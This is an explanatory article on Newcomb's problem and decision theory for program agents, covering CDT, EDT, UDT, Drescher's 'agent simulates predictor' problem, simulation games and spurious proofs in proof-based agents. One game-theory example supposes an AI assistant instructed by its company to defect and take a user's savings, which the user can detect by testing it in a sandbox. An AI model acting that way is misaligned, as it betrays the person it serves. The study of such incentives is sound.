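# Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor: when one-boxing succeeds, when it fails, and whether the agent would keep its decision procedure

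## What is Newcomb's problem, and why would anyone take one box?

Newcomb's problem is a puzzle in decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose given what it believes and wants. The physicist William Newcomb devised it in 1960, and the philosopher Robert Nozick introduced it to other philosophers in a 1969 essay. Decision theorists still disagree about the answer, and the problem is central to much of their disagreement about rational choice in general.

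An agent faces two boxes. The transparent one holds $1,000, and the opaque one holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take the opaque box alone (one-boxing) or take both (two-boxing), and it wants only to get as much money as possible. Some time earlier, a predictor, which many authors call Omega, predicted the agent's choice. It put the million in the opaque box if it expected one-boxing and left the box empty if it expected two-boxing. Nothing the agent does now can change what the boxes hold. The agent knows all this, and knows that the predictor has an excellent record. In a statement of the puzzle by Nozick, which Gardner printed in his 1974 *Scientific American* column, *Reflections on Newcomb's problem*, the predictor also leaves the opaque box empty if it expects the agent to let a random event decide.

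| | Predictor expected one-boxing | Predictor expected two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Agent takes the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Within each column, taking both boxes pays $1,000 more. But with a good predictor, agents who take one box nearly always end up in the top left cell, and agents who take both nearly always end up in the bottom right.

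### How accurate the predictor has to be

Let p be the probability that the predictor is right, and suppose that it is the same for one-boxers and two-boxers. The expected value of a choice is the sum of its possible payoffs, each multiplied by its probability. Some agents condition on the act: they ask how likely the million is supposing that they take one box, and then how likely it is supposing that they take both. For them the sums are

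- one-boxing: p × 1,000,000 + (1 − p) × 0 = 1,000,000p
- two-boxing: p × 1,000 + (1 − p) × 1,001,000 = 1,001,000 − 1,000,000p

One-boxing has the higher value when 2,000,000p is greater than 1,001,000, that is, when p is greater than 0.5005. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* does the same calculation in pounds for a predictor who is right 95% of the time, and gets £950,000 for one box and £51,000 for two.

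A predictor might be better at spotting one-boxers than two-boxers, or the reverse. David Lewis's condition in *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981) covers this case too. Conditioning favours one box whenever the probability of the million given one-boxing exceeds its probability given two-boxing by more than 0.001, because a thousandth of a million is the $1,000 that the one-boxer gives up. If the predictor has the same accuracy p for both kinds of agent, the difference is p − (1 − p), so p must again exceed 0.5005.

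So the predictor need only be slightly more accurate than a coin flip. The threshold is this low because the opaque box can hold far more money than the transparent one. With $900,000 in the transparent box, the break-even accuracy would be 0.95. The calculation also assumes that the agent values each additional dollar as much as the last. Many readers who wrote to *Scientific American* made this calculation and thought it settled the problem. Nozick, commenting on their letters in Gardner's column, pointed out that a different attitude to money would change the threshold. Still, the low figure means that the problem can't be dismissed just because nobody will ever meet an infallible predictor. In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) give the more modest example of an artificial agent whose programmers can predict with 90% accuracy whether it will cooperate with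 them.

### The case for taking both boxes

Causal decision theory (CDT) is the view that an agent should choose the act with the best expected causal effects. Its defenders reject the calculation above because it uses a different probability of a full box for each act. They hold that the probability should be the same for both, since the act does not cause the prediction. If q is the agent's probability that the million is there, one-boxing is worth 1,000,000q and two-boxing is worth 1,000,000q + 1,000. Two-boxing is worth $1,000 more for every value of q, and p does not affect the comparison.

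According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, this way of calculating expected utility goes back to a 1972 letter by Robert Stalnaker, whose idea Allan Gibbard and William Harper developed in 1978. Stalnaker replaced a conditional probability (how likely the box is to be full, given that I take one box) with the probability of a conditional (how likely it is that, if I were to take one box, the predictor would have filled it). The two probabilities usually agree, but they differ when an act is a sign of something good without helping to cause it.

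To see the case for taking both boxes, suppose that a friend has seen inside the opaque box and can signal which choice would leave the agent richer. The friend will signal "both" whether the box is empty or full. The agent therefore knows what a fully informed adviser would recommend, and can follow that advice even without such a friend. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* describes the difficulty for one-boxers, who refuse an option while knowing that it is the best one in light of all the facts.

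Nozick also argued by analogy, using the case of someone who does not know which of two men is his father. One of the men died in his thirties of an inherited disease, and the gene for it also inclines its carriers to scholarship. The son would rather be an academic than a baseball player, but he chooses baseball because choosing the academic life would be evidence that he has the gene. Nozick thought this reasoning "perfectly wild", since choosing a career cannot change who his father is. Two-boxers think that leaving the $1,000 behind is the same mistake.

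Two-boxers also have an answer to the fact that one-boxers end up rich. Lewis denied that two-boxers ever had a choice about the million. It was already missing when they chose, because "the riches were reserved for the irrational". A one-boxer who gets $1,000,000 could have had $1,001,000 by taking both boxes.

### The case for taking one box

Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the view that an agent should choose the act with the best expected outcome, conditional on having done it. Its defenders accept the first calculation. The only goal in the problem is money, and anyone can see beforehand that people who take one box get more of it. Ahmed and Price, in *Arntzenius on 'Why ain'cha rich?'* (2012), call this challenge to two-boxers the best-known argument for EDT. Readers' letters suggest that one-boxing also has popular support. Of the first 148 that reached *Scientific American*, 89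 favoured taking only the opaque box, 37 favoured taking both, and the rest proposed ways of cheating or thought the set-up impossible.

Lewis, a two-boxer, tried to show from premises both sides accept that a predictor could reward any kind of irrationality, so that one-boxers' wealth would not prove them rational. He concluded that he could not. If a predictor credibly announces that the million will go to whoever makes the choice that is irrational according to evidential decision theory (EDT), the announcement makes that choice evidence of getting the million. EDT then recommends the choice, which contradicts the description of it as irrational. An evidential decision theorist can lose out by surprise, but cannot expect in advance that the wrong choice will pay better, because under EDT that expectation would make it the right choice. Lewis still favoured taking two boxes and described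 the dispute as a standoff.

Nozick's analogy is harder for the one-boxer to answer, because the one-boxer must find a difference between a predictor and a gene. Yudkowsky (2010), in *Timeless Decision Theory*, found one by moving the decision earlier. In his example, a gene causes fatal throat abscesses and also makes people like chewing gum, which itself offers slight protection against the abscesses. A causal decision theorist who can bind himself to one-boxing before the prediction will do so, because the binding causes the predictor to fill the box. But he has no reason to swear off gum in advance, because that wouldn't change whether he has the gene.

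This shows that the two cases differ even by causal standards, but it does not refute CDT. Its defenders can reply, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, that cultivating a disposition to one-box can be rational beforehand, while one-boxing remains irrational once the boxes are in place. Yudkowsky's comparison also suggests a position outside the old debate, on which an agent ignores mere correlations, as with the gene, but takes into account that a predictor has modelled it. Two theories of this kind matter here. Under functional decision theory (FDT), which Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) set out in a paper of that name, the agent chooses as if fixing the output of its decision function everywhere that output matters, including in a predictor's model of it. Under updateless decision theory (UDT), the agent chooses the act or policy whose selection would have the best consequences,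 judged from its prior (the probabilities it starts with) without first updating on observations. UDT began in 2009 with Wei Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong.

### When the agent and the predictor are programs

The philosophers' versions leave the predictor's ability unexplained, while Dai described predictors as programs. His post asks the reader to imagine being the decision algorithm of an artificial agent, with access to its own source code S and a string X that records all its memories and observations. The algorithm has to choose an output Y by considering what follows from S returning Y on input X rather than some other output Z. Every program that calls S on X will receive Y. The choice also affects any program that contains no copy of S but has a different subroutine that always gives the same output as S. An accurate predictor is a program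 of one of these two kinds.

Newcomb's problem needs only three programs, and none of them takes an input. A() is the agent, and it returns 1 for one-boxing or 2 for two-boxing. Ω() is the predictor: Ω() = 1 means that it predicts one-boxing, and Ω() = 2 that it predicts two-boxing. U() is the whole situation, and it returns the payoff:

```
U():
    if Ω() = 1 then box = 1,000,000, otherwise box = 0
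    if A() = 1 then return box
    if A() = 2 then return box + 1,000
```

The agent can have the source code of all three programs, including its own, since a standard programming construction lets a program contain a complete copy of itself. The prediction is now a computation, so an agent with enough time could in principle carry it out.

When the problem is written this way, the question "what if I took both boxes?" becomes odd. A() is a fixed program with no random element and no input, so whether it returns 1 or 2 is already determined before anyone runs it. If it returns 1, asking what would happen if it returned 2 is like asking what would happen if 7 × 8 were 57. A deterministic procedure takes exactly one action, so comparing its options requires an account of what "would happen" in cases that cannot arise. Soares and Fallenstein treat this as the central difficulty of the subject.

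Neither evidential nor causal decision theory gives a satisfactory account of what would happen if the agent chose differently. An evidential reasoner conditions on each act, which means dividing by the act's probability. If it has already worked out its own choice, it gives the other act probability zero, so the conditional probability is undefined. A causal reasoner changes the output of the agent's program, A(), in its model of the situation and holds fixed everything the act does not cause, including the predictor's output, Ω(). If Ω() makes its prediction by running a copy of A, the causal reasoner is considering a case where the same program returns 2 in the agent and 1 in the predictor.

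*A Comparison of Decision Algorithms on Newcomblike Problems* (Altair, 2013) uses two calculators to illustrate a correlation that the causal picture leaves out. Maya engineers and Chinese cartographers, who have never had any contact, each build a calculator and use it to multiply 758,439 by 990,452. An observer inspects both calculators and confirms that they work, but does not know the product. If she reads the third digit on one, she knows the third digit on the other, because both compute the same thing. No signal passed between the calculators, and a common cause in their history doesn't explain why the reading is informative, since she already knew the full state of both machines.

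A program can find out what another program returns by running it, but this doesn't always work if both programs try it. If A() begins by running Ω(), and Ω() begins by running A(), each waits for the other and neither returns anything. At least one of them has to reason about the other's code without running it, and the rigorous way to do that is to prove what the code returns.

### Formal systems, and what they cannot prove about themselves

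A formal system consists of a precise language, a list of starting statements (the axioms) and rules for deriving new statements from old ones. A proof is a finite list of statements, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a rule. The system "proves" a statement if a proof of that statement exists in the system. Checking a proof is mechanical, so a program can do it. A program can also search for proofs by checking all possible lists in order of length.

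Two formal systems recur in this subject. Peano arithmetic (PA) has axioms for the whole numbers, addition and multiplication, and a principle of induction, by which something holds of every number if it holds of 0, and holds of n + 1 whenever it holds of n. One can encode the steps of a running program as numbers, so "A() = 1" can be written as a statement of arithmetic. If A() does return 1, PA proves it, since writing out the run step by step amounts to a proof. ZFC, or Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory with the axiom of choice, is the standard foundation for mathematics. It proves everything that PA proves about numbers, and much more.

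A system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. In ordinary logic a contradiction implies every statement, so an inconsistent system proves everything in its language and is useless for determining what is true. A system is sound if it proves only true statements. This is a stronger requirement, because a consistent system can still prove falsehoods. For example, if PA is consistent, it stays consistent when we add the false axiom "PA is inconsistent".

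In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel showed that no consistent system S with mechanically checkable proofs and enough arithmetic can prove its own consistency. He constructed a statement G that is equivalent to "S does not prove G". Suppose S proved G. Checking that proof is a routine calculation, so S would also prove that a proof of G exists, which contradicts G. A consistent S therefore does not prove G. S is strong enough to carry out this reasoning itself, so it proves "if S is consistent, then S does not prove G", which amounts to "if S is consistent, then G". If S also proved its own consistency, it would prove G, which a consistent S cannot do.

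A consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own soundness either, because a proof that all its theorems are true would yield a proof that "0 = 1" is not among them. A stronger system can sometimes prove that a weaker one is sound. ZFC, for example, proves that PA is consistent and that everything PA proves about arithmetic is true. An agent that reasons in ZFC can therefore prove that a predictor confined to PA never proves a false statement about what the agent will do. If PA is consistent, the predictor cannot prove the same about its own reasoning or the agent's.

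## How can being able to predict the predictor cost an agent money?

In April 2010 the computer scientist Gary Drescher proposed a version of Newcomb's problem in which the agent can compute the prediction itself. The problem is called "agent simulates predictor", or ASP. Vladimir Slepnev published it on LessWrong in 2011 with Drescher's permission, and added a formal version in which the agent and the predictor are both programs.

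Drescher gave much of the credit to Wei Dai and others, who had been discussing a similar difficulty in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect. They get $2 each if both cooperate and $1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $3 and the other gets nothing. Suppose one player, the stronger, can simulate the other. Whatever move the simulation reveals, defecting pays the stronger player $1 more than cooperating. The weaker player can foresee this without simulating anything, so it defects too, and both end up with $1. If the weaker player could count on the stronger one to match its move, it would cooperate and both would get $2.

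In 2003 Dai had suggested that the disadvantages of intelligence might help explain why humans are not cleverer. In his model, people play the Prisoner's Dilemma repeatedly with changing partners, and only the clever ones can tell which rounds will go unrecorded. The others expect clever players to defect in those rounds, and cooperation can collapse for everyone. One reader objected that the harm in this model comes from a reputation for cleverness rather than from cleverness itself, which is also the case in ASP.

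### The argument step by step

Drescher's agent follows UDT and has enough computing power to run the predictor's program from start to finish. The predictor cannot run the agent, so it relies on abstract reasoning about the agent's decision procedure and computing power.

The agent runs Ω(), gets a definite answer, and learns from it whether the million is in the opaque box. In either case, taking both boxes yields $1,000 more, so the agent takes both.

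This argument doesn't depend on the result of the simulation, so the predictor can follow it too. The predictor knows that the agent will compute the prediction, treat it as settled and then prefer both boxes, so it returns 2 and leaves the opaque box empty. The agent correctly simulates this prediction, takes both boxes as predicted, and gets $1,000.

A program that consists only of the instruction "return 1" can't simulate anything, and it would take one box even if someone showed it that both were full. The predictor immediately predicts that it will one-box, so the program gets $1,000,000, which is $999,000 more than the agent that can predict the predictor gets.

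The usual evidential argument for one-boxing requires the million to be more probable given one-boxing than given two-boxing. Drescher's agent has computed the prediction, so it assigns the million a probability of 0 or 1, and conditioning on an act doesn't change that. An evidential reasoner in this position therefore takes both boxes, as a causal reasoner does. UDT was supposed to do better than either, but in its original form the agent ignores only what it has observed and still uses what it has deduced. As Drescher put it, the agent "does not regard the prediction outcome as contingent on the agent's computation".

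If the predictor understands that an agent would take both boxes on finding the million there, it leaves the million out, and the agent never gets the $1,001,000 that makes two-boxing look attractive when the box is full. If the predictor mistook the agent for the one-line program, the agent would collect the $1,001,000. So being able to simulate the predictor costs the agent money only when the predictor knows about this ability and knows what the agent will do with the result.

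Readers suggested at the time that a person in this position might refuse to work out the prediction. But it was hard to find a general theory that would recommend this, because the versions of UDT then available had no step at which an agent could decide to stop thinking.

### Is the set-up coherent?

In ASP, only the agent runs the other party, so the two don't get caught in the endless loop of two programs that each run the other, as some readers suspected. The predictor reasons about the agent in general terms, much as a weak chess player can be sure that a strong chess program will beat her without being able to work out its moves. Because the predictor's reasoning ends, the agent's simulation of it does too. *Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* gives another way to avoid the loop, in which one program has more computing power and the other has stronger axioms that let it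 prove the first program's formal system is sound. Each can then find out in its own way what the other does.

Other readers appealed to the halting problem, but it does not rule out predicting an agent capable of arbitrary computation. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no single program can determine, for every possible program, whether it eventually stops. The predictor has to deal with only one agent, and many particular programs are easy to predict, including the one that returns 1. We can also stipulate that the agent and the predictor always halt.

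The method behind Turing's proof does show that some agents defeat prediction. A deterministic agent that has computed Ω() can respond to it in four ways:

| How the agent responds to the prediction | Which prediction would be correct | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Takes one box regardless | One-boxing | $1,000,000 |
| Takes both boxes regardless | Two-boxing | $1,000 |
| Does what the predictor expects | Either | $1,000,000 or $1,000 |
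| Does the opposite | Neither | $1,001,000 or $0 |

Only the contrarian in the last row is impossible to predict accurately. Drescher's agent, which belongs in the second row, takes both boxes whatever the simulation shows, so exactly one prediction is correct, and the predictor can find it.

Even the contrarian causes no contradiction if the rules cover the case where the predictor fails. In *Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor*, the predictor fills the box only if it finds a proof that the agent one-boxes. A sound predictor cannot find such a proof about the contrarian, because finding it would fill the box and make the contrarian take both. So the box stays empty, which counts as a prediction of two-boxing. The contrarian does the opposite, taking only the empty box, and gets nothing.

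The story makes two assumptions that can both hold, although some complain that they contradict each other. To work out the prediction, we assume that it responds to what the agent will do, but to work out the agent's choice, we assume that the prediction stays the same whatever the agent does. The first assumption compares different agents, for which the predictor gives different outputs, such as 1 for the one-line program and 2 for Drescher's agent. The second concerns one predictor examining one agent, and that computation has a single result. Similarly, the total on a restaurant bill depends on what the diners ordered, but a diner who has read the total treats it as settled.

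The problem is therefore consistent, but it remains unclear whether the agent is right to treat the prediction like the bill. One participant in the early discussions thought so and compared the predictor to a rock. On this view, the prediction is an unfavourable fact that the problem stipulates, and the agent makes the best of it. The reply was that the predictor, unlike a rock, reasoned about how this agent would use the result of a simulation, and would have reached a different answer about a different agent. This disagreement is about whether the loss is the agent's fault, not whether the problem is consistent.

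### Losing to a weaker player

Being able to predict another player can also cost an agent money outside Newcomb's problem. Soares and Fallenstein describe a game of Slepnev's in which a human plays against an agent that follows UDT and can fully simulate the human. Each player writes down an integer from 0 to 10. If the two numbers add up to 10 or less, each player receives the number of dollars they wrote down. Otherwise, neither gets anything.

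The human does not know how UDT works, but has heard that it is a very powerful predictor. She reasons that if she writes 9, the agent will predict this and write 1, so she can safely write 9. The agent simulates her and sees that she writes 9. It writes 1, because any larger number would take the sum above 10. The agent gets $1 and the human gets $9.

Her reasoning works for any number n up to 9, since the agent's best reply is 10 − n and gives it at least $1. It fails at 10 because the agent then gets nothing whatever it writes, so she can't rely on it to write 0. The highest demand the agent has a positive reason to accept is therefore 9.

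If this human knew she was playing a program that always writes 5, her best reply would be 5, and the program would get $5 instead of $1. As in ASP, the simple program does well because it does not adapt to what the other player will do.

Soares and Fallenstein describe the human as having an "epistemic high ground" or "first mover advantage", although neither player has to write before the other. The agent calculates the human's number before choosing its own, so it treats her number as fixed. The human knows only the rule by which the agent will respond, but she earns more by knowing that rule than the agent does by knowing her number. Soares and Fallenstein find it unsatisfactory that greater predictive power can harm an agent.

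The game is less puzzling than ASP in one respect, because the human exploits the agent and takes the money it gives up. In Newcomb's problem, nobody gains when the predictor leaves the box empty.

### When simulating another player helps and when it harms

Knowing the other player's move is often an advantage. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who can simulate her opponent wins every round. *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2023) studies how the effect of simulating the other player varies from game to game.

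Kovařík and colleagues start with any two-player game with finitely many actions and give one player the extra option of simulating the other at a cost c. If she simulates, she learns exactly what the other player will do and makes the best reply, so she gets the most she could have got against that action, minus c. The other player does not learn whether a simulation took place. The researchers then look for the Nash equilibria of the enlarged game, which are the pairs of strategies where neither player could gain by changing strategy alone.

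In their main example, Alice has $100,000 in savings and is deciding whether to let an AI assistant from a company called Bobble manage them. If she trusts it and Bobble has instructed it to cooperate, Alice and Bobble each gain $25,000. If Bobble has instructed it to defect, Alice loses her $100,000 and Bobble gets $150,000. If she walks out, neither gains anything. Without simulation, Bobble is so likely to defect in equilibrium that Alice walks out.

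Suppose now that Bobble shares source code, and that for $7,000 Alice can hire a programmer to test the assistant in a sandbox. The old equilibrium remains, but there is a new one in which Bobble defects 7% of the time. Alice simulates with probability 5/6 and otherwise trusts Bobble blindly. In thousands of dollars, her expected payoffs are

- trusting blindly: 0.93 × 25 − 0.07 × 100 = 16.25
- simulating: 0.93 × 25 − 7 = 16.25

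Alice gets the same amount on average whether or not she checks, so she has no reason to change how often she checks. Bobble gets $25,000 from cooperating and the same on average from defecting, since defecting gets it $150,000 in the one case out of six where Alice does not check. Alice is $16,250 better off than if she had walked out, and Bobble is $25,000 better off.

Alice simulates with the same probability, 5/6, at any cost between zero and $20,000, because that probability keeps Bobble indifferent between cooperating and defecting. Each $1,000 reduction in the cost instead lowers Bobble's rate of defection by one percentage point.

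Simulation can benefit both players in a class of games. Kovařík and colleagues consider games in which both players would do better than in any ordinary equilibrium if the player who can be simulated could publicly commit to an action first, so only a lack of trust prevents cooperation. They prove that simulation creates an equilibrium that is strictly better for both players if the cost deducted from the simulator's payoff is low enough and any replies that are equally good for the simulator are also equally good for the other player. In zero-sum games, where one player's gain is always the other's loss, simulation never leaves the simulator worse off.

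Outside these classes, being able to predict the predictor can cost an agent money. In the small game below, Row may simulate Column. Row's payoffs are listed first.

| | Column plays left | Column plays right |
|---|---|---|
| Row plays up | 0, 3 | 1, 2 |
| Row plays down | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

Column gets 1 more from left than from right whatever Row does, so Row can count on her playing left. Row plays down and gets 2. Now suppose Row simulates Column for free. If Column expects this, she reasons that Row will play down if she plays left, which gives her 1, and up if she plays right, which gives her 2. She therefore plays right, and Row gets 1.

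Row loses half its payoff here by gaining a free option that it need not use. The original equilibrium still exists when simulation is free, but it is no longer robust to small mistakes by the players. If someone paid Row to simulate, that equilibrium would no longer exist.

This game is the closest of their examples to ASP, but their framework would not show a loss in Newcomb's problem itself. Suppose the predictor is a second player who wants only to be right. Two-boxing pays the agent more against either prediction, so in equilibrium the agent takes both boxes and gets $1,000, with or without simulation. Standard game theory assumes that players reason like causal decision theorists, who would not get the million even without simulation. ASP troubles people who thought an agent following their theory would win the million in the ordinary case, and then found that the agent loses it when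 given extra computing power.

The game of writing down integers fits the framework better. Without simulation it has many equilibria, including an even split and splits that favour either player. Kovařík and colleagues discuss simpler games such as Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each wants the other to swerve. Chicken has two equilibria that each favour a different driver, and a third in which both choose at random and do worse. If someone pays one driver to simulate the other, only the equilibrium that favours the simulated driver remains. The simulator loses by this if the players would otherwise have reached the equilibrium that favours her, and gains if both would have chosen at random.

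Sometimes simulation harms both players. In another of their examples, one player proposes a joint business that will earn each of them 100. The second player would keep the profits in an account with a four-letter password. If the first player guesses the password, she ends up with 200 and her partner with −10, but a wrong guess sends her to prison, for a payoff of −999. She wouldn't risk a guess, so the partner agrees and both profit. But if she can cheaply simulate her partner choosing the password, she would steal the money. The partner foresees this and refuses to join, so neither earns the 100. In some games, the players can benefit from simulation only if it is neither free nor too expensive to use.

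Kovařík and colleagues prove that it is co-NP-hard to determine whether simulation creates an equilibrium at least as good for both players as every equilibrium of the original game, which means that nobody knows a fast method that works for every game. The task is much easier when simulation is cheap and the game has no coincidental ties between payoffs, because finding all the equilibria then takes time proportional to the size of the payoff table.

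These results assume that the simulation is perfectly reliable and that only one player can simulate the other. The agent in Drescher's problem has both advantages. Kovařík and colleagues also assume that a simulator always makes the best reply to what she learns, which is what hurts Row in the small game above. If Column could rely on Row to play down in response to right, accepting 0 when 1 was available, she would go back to playing left and Row would get 2. Drescher's agent would likewise have to be willing to leave the extra $1,000 behind even after calculating that the million is there.

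## When does an agent that reasons about its predictor take one box and get the million?

An agent can win the million by reasoning about the predictor without working out the prediction. It can then know that the box is full if it takes one box, without knowing whether the box is full, so it never has to leave $1,000 beside a box it knows is full. To show that such an agent is possible, we need an exact description of how it reasons.

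Proof-based UDT is a version of updateless decision theory that searches for proofs that an action implies a payoff. It looks for the best payoff first and takes the action named in the first proof it finds. Vladimir Slepnev described an early agent of this general kind in *What a reduction of “could” could look like* (2010), building on ideas of Vladimir Nesov, Dai and Yudkowsky. For Newcomb's problem the program is short:

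```
A():
    for payoff u = 1,001,000, then 1,000,000, then 1,000, then 0:
        for action a = 1, then 2:
            if S proves "A() = a implies U() = u" in at most N symbols:
                return a
    return 2
```

S is the formal system the agent reasons in, and N limits the length of the proofs it considers. U() can return only the four payoffs. If the agent finds no proof, it takes both boxes.

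This program doesn't refer to predictors, and nobody has to tell the agent where in U() its own choice matters. Soares and Fallenstein count this as an advantage over a second approach, which graphs the logical connections between programs. That approach requires someone to first identify every copy of the agent, including copies in another programming language. A proof searcher needs no separate method for identifying copies, because a proof about the payoff must account for them anyway.

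In the simplest case, the ordinary problem, the predictor runs the agent's program, so Ω() = A(). If A() = 1, then Ω() = 1, the box holds the million, and U() returns 1,000,000. If A() = 2, the box is empty and U() returns 1,000. S can prove both conditionals from the code of U() without examining how A() works. An agent that compared these two payoffs would take one box, but S might also prove other conditionals.

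### Valid proofs that mislead the agent

In logic, "P implies Q" is true whenever P is false, whether or not Q is true. Suppose the agent takes both boxes. Then "A() = 1 implies U() = 0" is true, and so is "A() = 1 implies U() = 1,001,000". Once S proves that A() = 2, it can prove both implications in a few more lines. These proofs are valid but spurious, meaning that they are available only because the agent does not take the action in question.

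A spurious proof can lead the agent to make the choice that makes the proof valid. It would be harmless if it became available only after the agent had chosen. Benson-Tilsen (2014), in *UDT with Known Search Order*, worked out how this problem arises for agents that know the order of their own search. These agents have no limit on proof length and consult a halting oracle, an imaginary device that reports whether a given statement has a proof.

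His theorem applies to an agent that searches from the bottom up in the ordinary Newcomb's problem. For each action, the agent tries the payoffs 0, 1,000, 1,000,000 and 1,001,000 in that order and records the first one it can prove. It then takes the action with the higher record, and takes both boxes if the records are equal. This looks like a sensible procedure, but the agent two-boxes:

1. Suppose S proves that the agent does not one-box. Then S also proves "A() = 1 implies U() = 0", since a false premise implies anything.
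2. The payoff 0 is first on the list, so the agent records 0 for one-boxing.
3. Its record for two-boxing cannot be lower than 0, and it takes both boxes in a tie. So it does not one-box.
4. S can carry out steps 1 to 3 itself. It therefore proves "if S proves that the agent does not one-box, then the agent does not one-box".
5. It follows that S proves that the agent does not one-box, so what step 1 merely supposed is the case.

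The last step uses a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. By this theorem, if S proves "if S proves P, then P", then S proves P. The theorem follows from Gödel's result that no consistent system of this kind proves its own consistency. Suppose S did not prove P. Then adding "not P" to S as an axiom would give a consistent system. This larger system would prove both "if S proves P, then P" and "not P", so it would prove that S does not prove P. That is equivalent to the larger system being consistent, so the larger system would prove its own consistency, which contradicts Gödel's result. So S must prove P.

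The bottom-up agent gets $1,000 from a predictor that would have given it a million for taking one box, even though its proofs contain no errors. It records 0 for one-boxing because it does not one-box, and that recorded 0 leads it to take both boxes.

Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, describe the same trap with a $5 bill and a $10 bill. Their agent takes the $5 if it finds a proof that doing so pays more, and otherwise takes the $10. If it searches long enough, it always takes the $5, because it proves that taking the $10 would get it nothing. They stress that the agent can't escape by learning more or thinking longer, since the proof is valid and taking the $5 keeps it valid.

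Perhaps the agent should remain a little unsure about what it will do, so that no action is impossible. A reader of Slepnev's *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (2011) suggested giving each copy of the agent a small probability p of being swapped for a program that acts at random. The reply was that this works if both copies are always swapped together, but probably not if they are swapped independently. Suppose the swaps are independent, p is 1%, and the agent is a two-boxer. The copy that makes the choice takes one box only if it is swapped, while the copy inside the predictor still takes two boxes with probability 99.5%. So when the agent one-boxes by accident, the box is nearly always empty, and conditioning on one-boxing again makes it look worthless.

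Demski and Garrabrant give another reason for doubt, which is that an agent's uncertainty can give it a well-defined expectation about an action without making that expectation sensible. For example, an agent that almost always goes left might go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. The agent would then associate going right with being damaged, and might keep going left for that reason alone.

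### Why the search starts with the highest payoff

Proof-based UDT avoids the trap by searching for proofs of the highest payoff first. In the ordinary problem, the agent's first pass looks for a proof that some action implies a payoff of $1,001,000. If it found one, it would take that action, making the premise of that implication true. If S is sound, it proves only truths, so the agent would then get $1,001,000. But that payoff requires the agent to take both boxes while the predictor, running the same program, returns 1. This is impossible, so the first pass finds no such proof.

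S therefore has no short proof that the agent avoids either action. A proof of "A() ≠ 1" would lead in a few more lines to a proof of "A() = 1 implies U() = 1,001,000", which the agent would have found in the first pass. The same holds for "A() ≠ 2". So the agent reaches its second pass without finding a spurious proof, finds the genuine proof that one-boxing yields $1,000,000, and takes one box.

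Slepnev's 2010 post gives a general explanation. Most of the conditionals an agent considers have false premises, because it will take only one action. When the agent acts on a conditional, it makes the premise true, so even a spurious promise of the highest payoff would have to come true. But a spurious threat of a low payoff can make the bottom-up agent avoid an action, and the agent then never tests whether the threat was true.

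Spurious proofs still exist for the top-down agent. Its program stops and returns 1, so S can prove "A() = 1" by writing out the whole run, and can then prove that two-boxing would yield $1,001,000. But the agent can't find these proofs, because the run includes its entire search, and writing that out takes far more than the N symbols a proof is allowed. Slepnev's 2011 version has no length limit. It uses a halting oracle and a diagonal step instead, in which the agent immediately takes any action that S proves it will not take.

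Benson-Tilsen showed that agents of the type he studied are guaranteed the best available result only if they search in the right order. When such an agent is given only a list of actions and a list of possible payoffs, it must start, for every action, with the highest possible payoff or with a fictitious payoff higher than any real one. If it starts with a lower payoff for even one action, there is some problem in which it passes over that action, however good the action is.

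Searching for the shortest proofs first is not a safe alternative. *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT* (Slepnev, 2012) describes a world that pays 5 for action 1 and 10 for anything else. The agent acts on any valid proof it receives from a separate program, which looks only for proofs that action 1 is best. If the program finds one, the agent takes action 1, and the claim that other actions would pay no more than 5 becomes true because the agent takes none of them. By Löb's theorem, such a proof exists.

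Suppose the world performs a long calculation before paying the 10. A genuine proof that the other action pays 10 must include the steps of that calculation, which makes it longer, while the spurious proof can omit them and stay about the same length. An agent that favours short proofs may then find the spurious one first. If the calculation ended in a payoff of 0 instead of 10, the agent could make the right choice for a spurious reason.

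The guarantee also covers only an agent evaluating its own choice. Soares and Fallenstein consider a program that always returns "Low", in a world that pays 3 for "High", 2 for "Med" and 1 for "Low". PA proves that the program never returns "Med", so it also proves that if the program returns "Med", the payoff is 3. Someone using the same top-down search to advise the program could so recommend "Med", although "High" pays more. A proof-based agent would act on such a proof and thereby show that the proof system is unsound, but this program returns "Low" whatever PA proves.

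### What a stronger system knows about a predictor that uses PA

So far the predictor has simply run the agent. A predictor that works by proof is harder to reason about, because the agent must know what the predictor is able to prove. Patrick LaVictoire's post *Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* gives a case in which the agent succeeds. The predictor searches through proofs in PA with no limit on their length:

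```
Ω():
    go through all proofs in PA, one after another:
        if the proof establishes "A() = 1" then return 1
        if the proof establishes "A() = 2" then return 2
```

If PA proved neither statement, the box would stay empty. The agent is the proof-based agent above, with ZFC as its system S and a limit of N symbols. So the predictor can search longer than the agent, but the agent has stronger axioms.

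LaVictoire's argument depends on a lemma about any program A() that returns 1 or 2. If ZFC has a short proof that A() stops within some stated number of steps, then ZFC also has a short proof that the statements "A() = 1" and "PA proves that A() = 1" are equivalent.

One direction, that A() = 1 if PA proves "A() = 1", follows from ZFC's proof that PA is sound. Slepnev explains why in *No one knows what Peano arithmetic doesn’t know*. The ordinary whole numbers satisfy PA's axioms, so if PA proves that a program stops after some number of steps, the program does stop after an ordinary whole number of steps.

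The other direction relies on PA's step-by-step proof of the program's run, a kind of proof that Slepnev calls "long and boring". A general argument about programs and proofs is enough to prove in ZFC that PA has such a proof whenever the program returns 1, so the long proof doesn't have to be written out.

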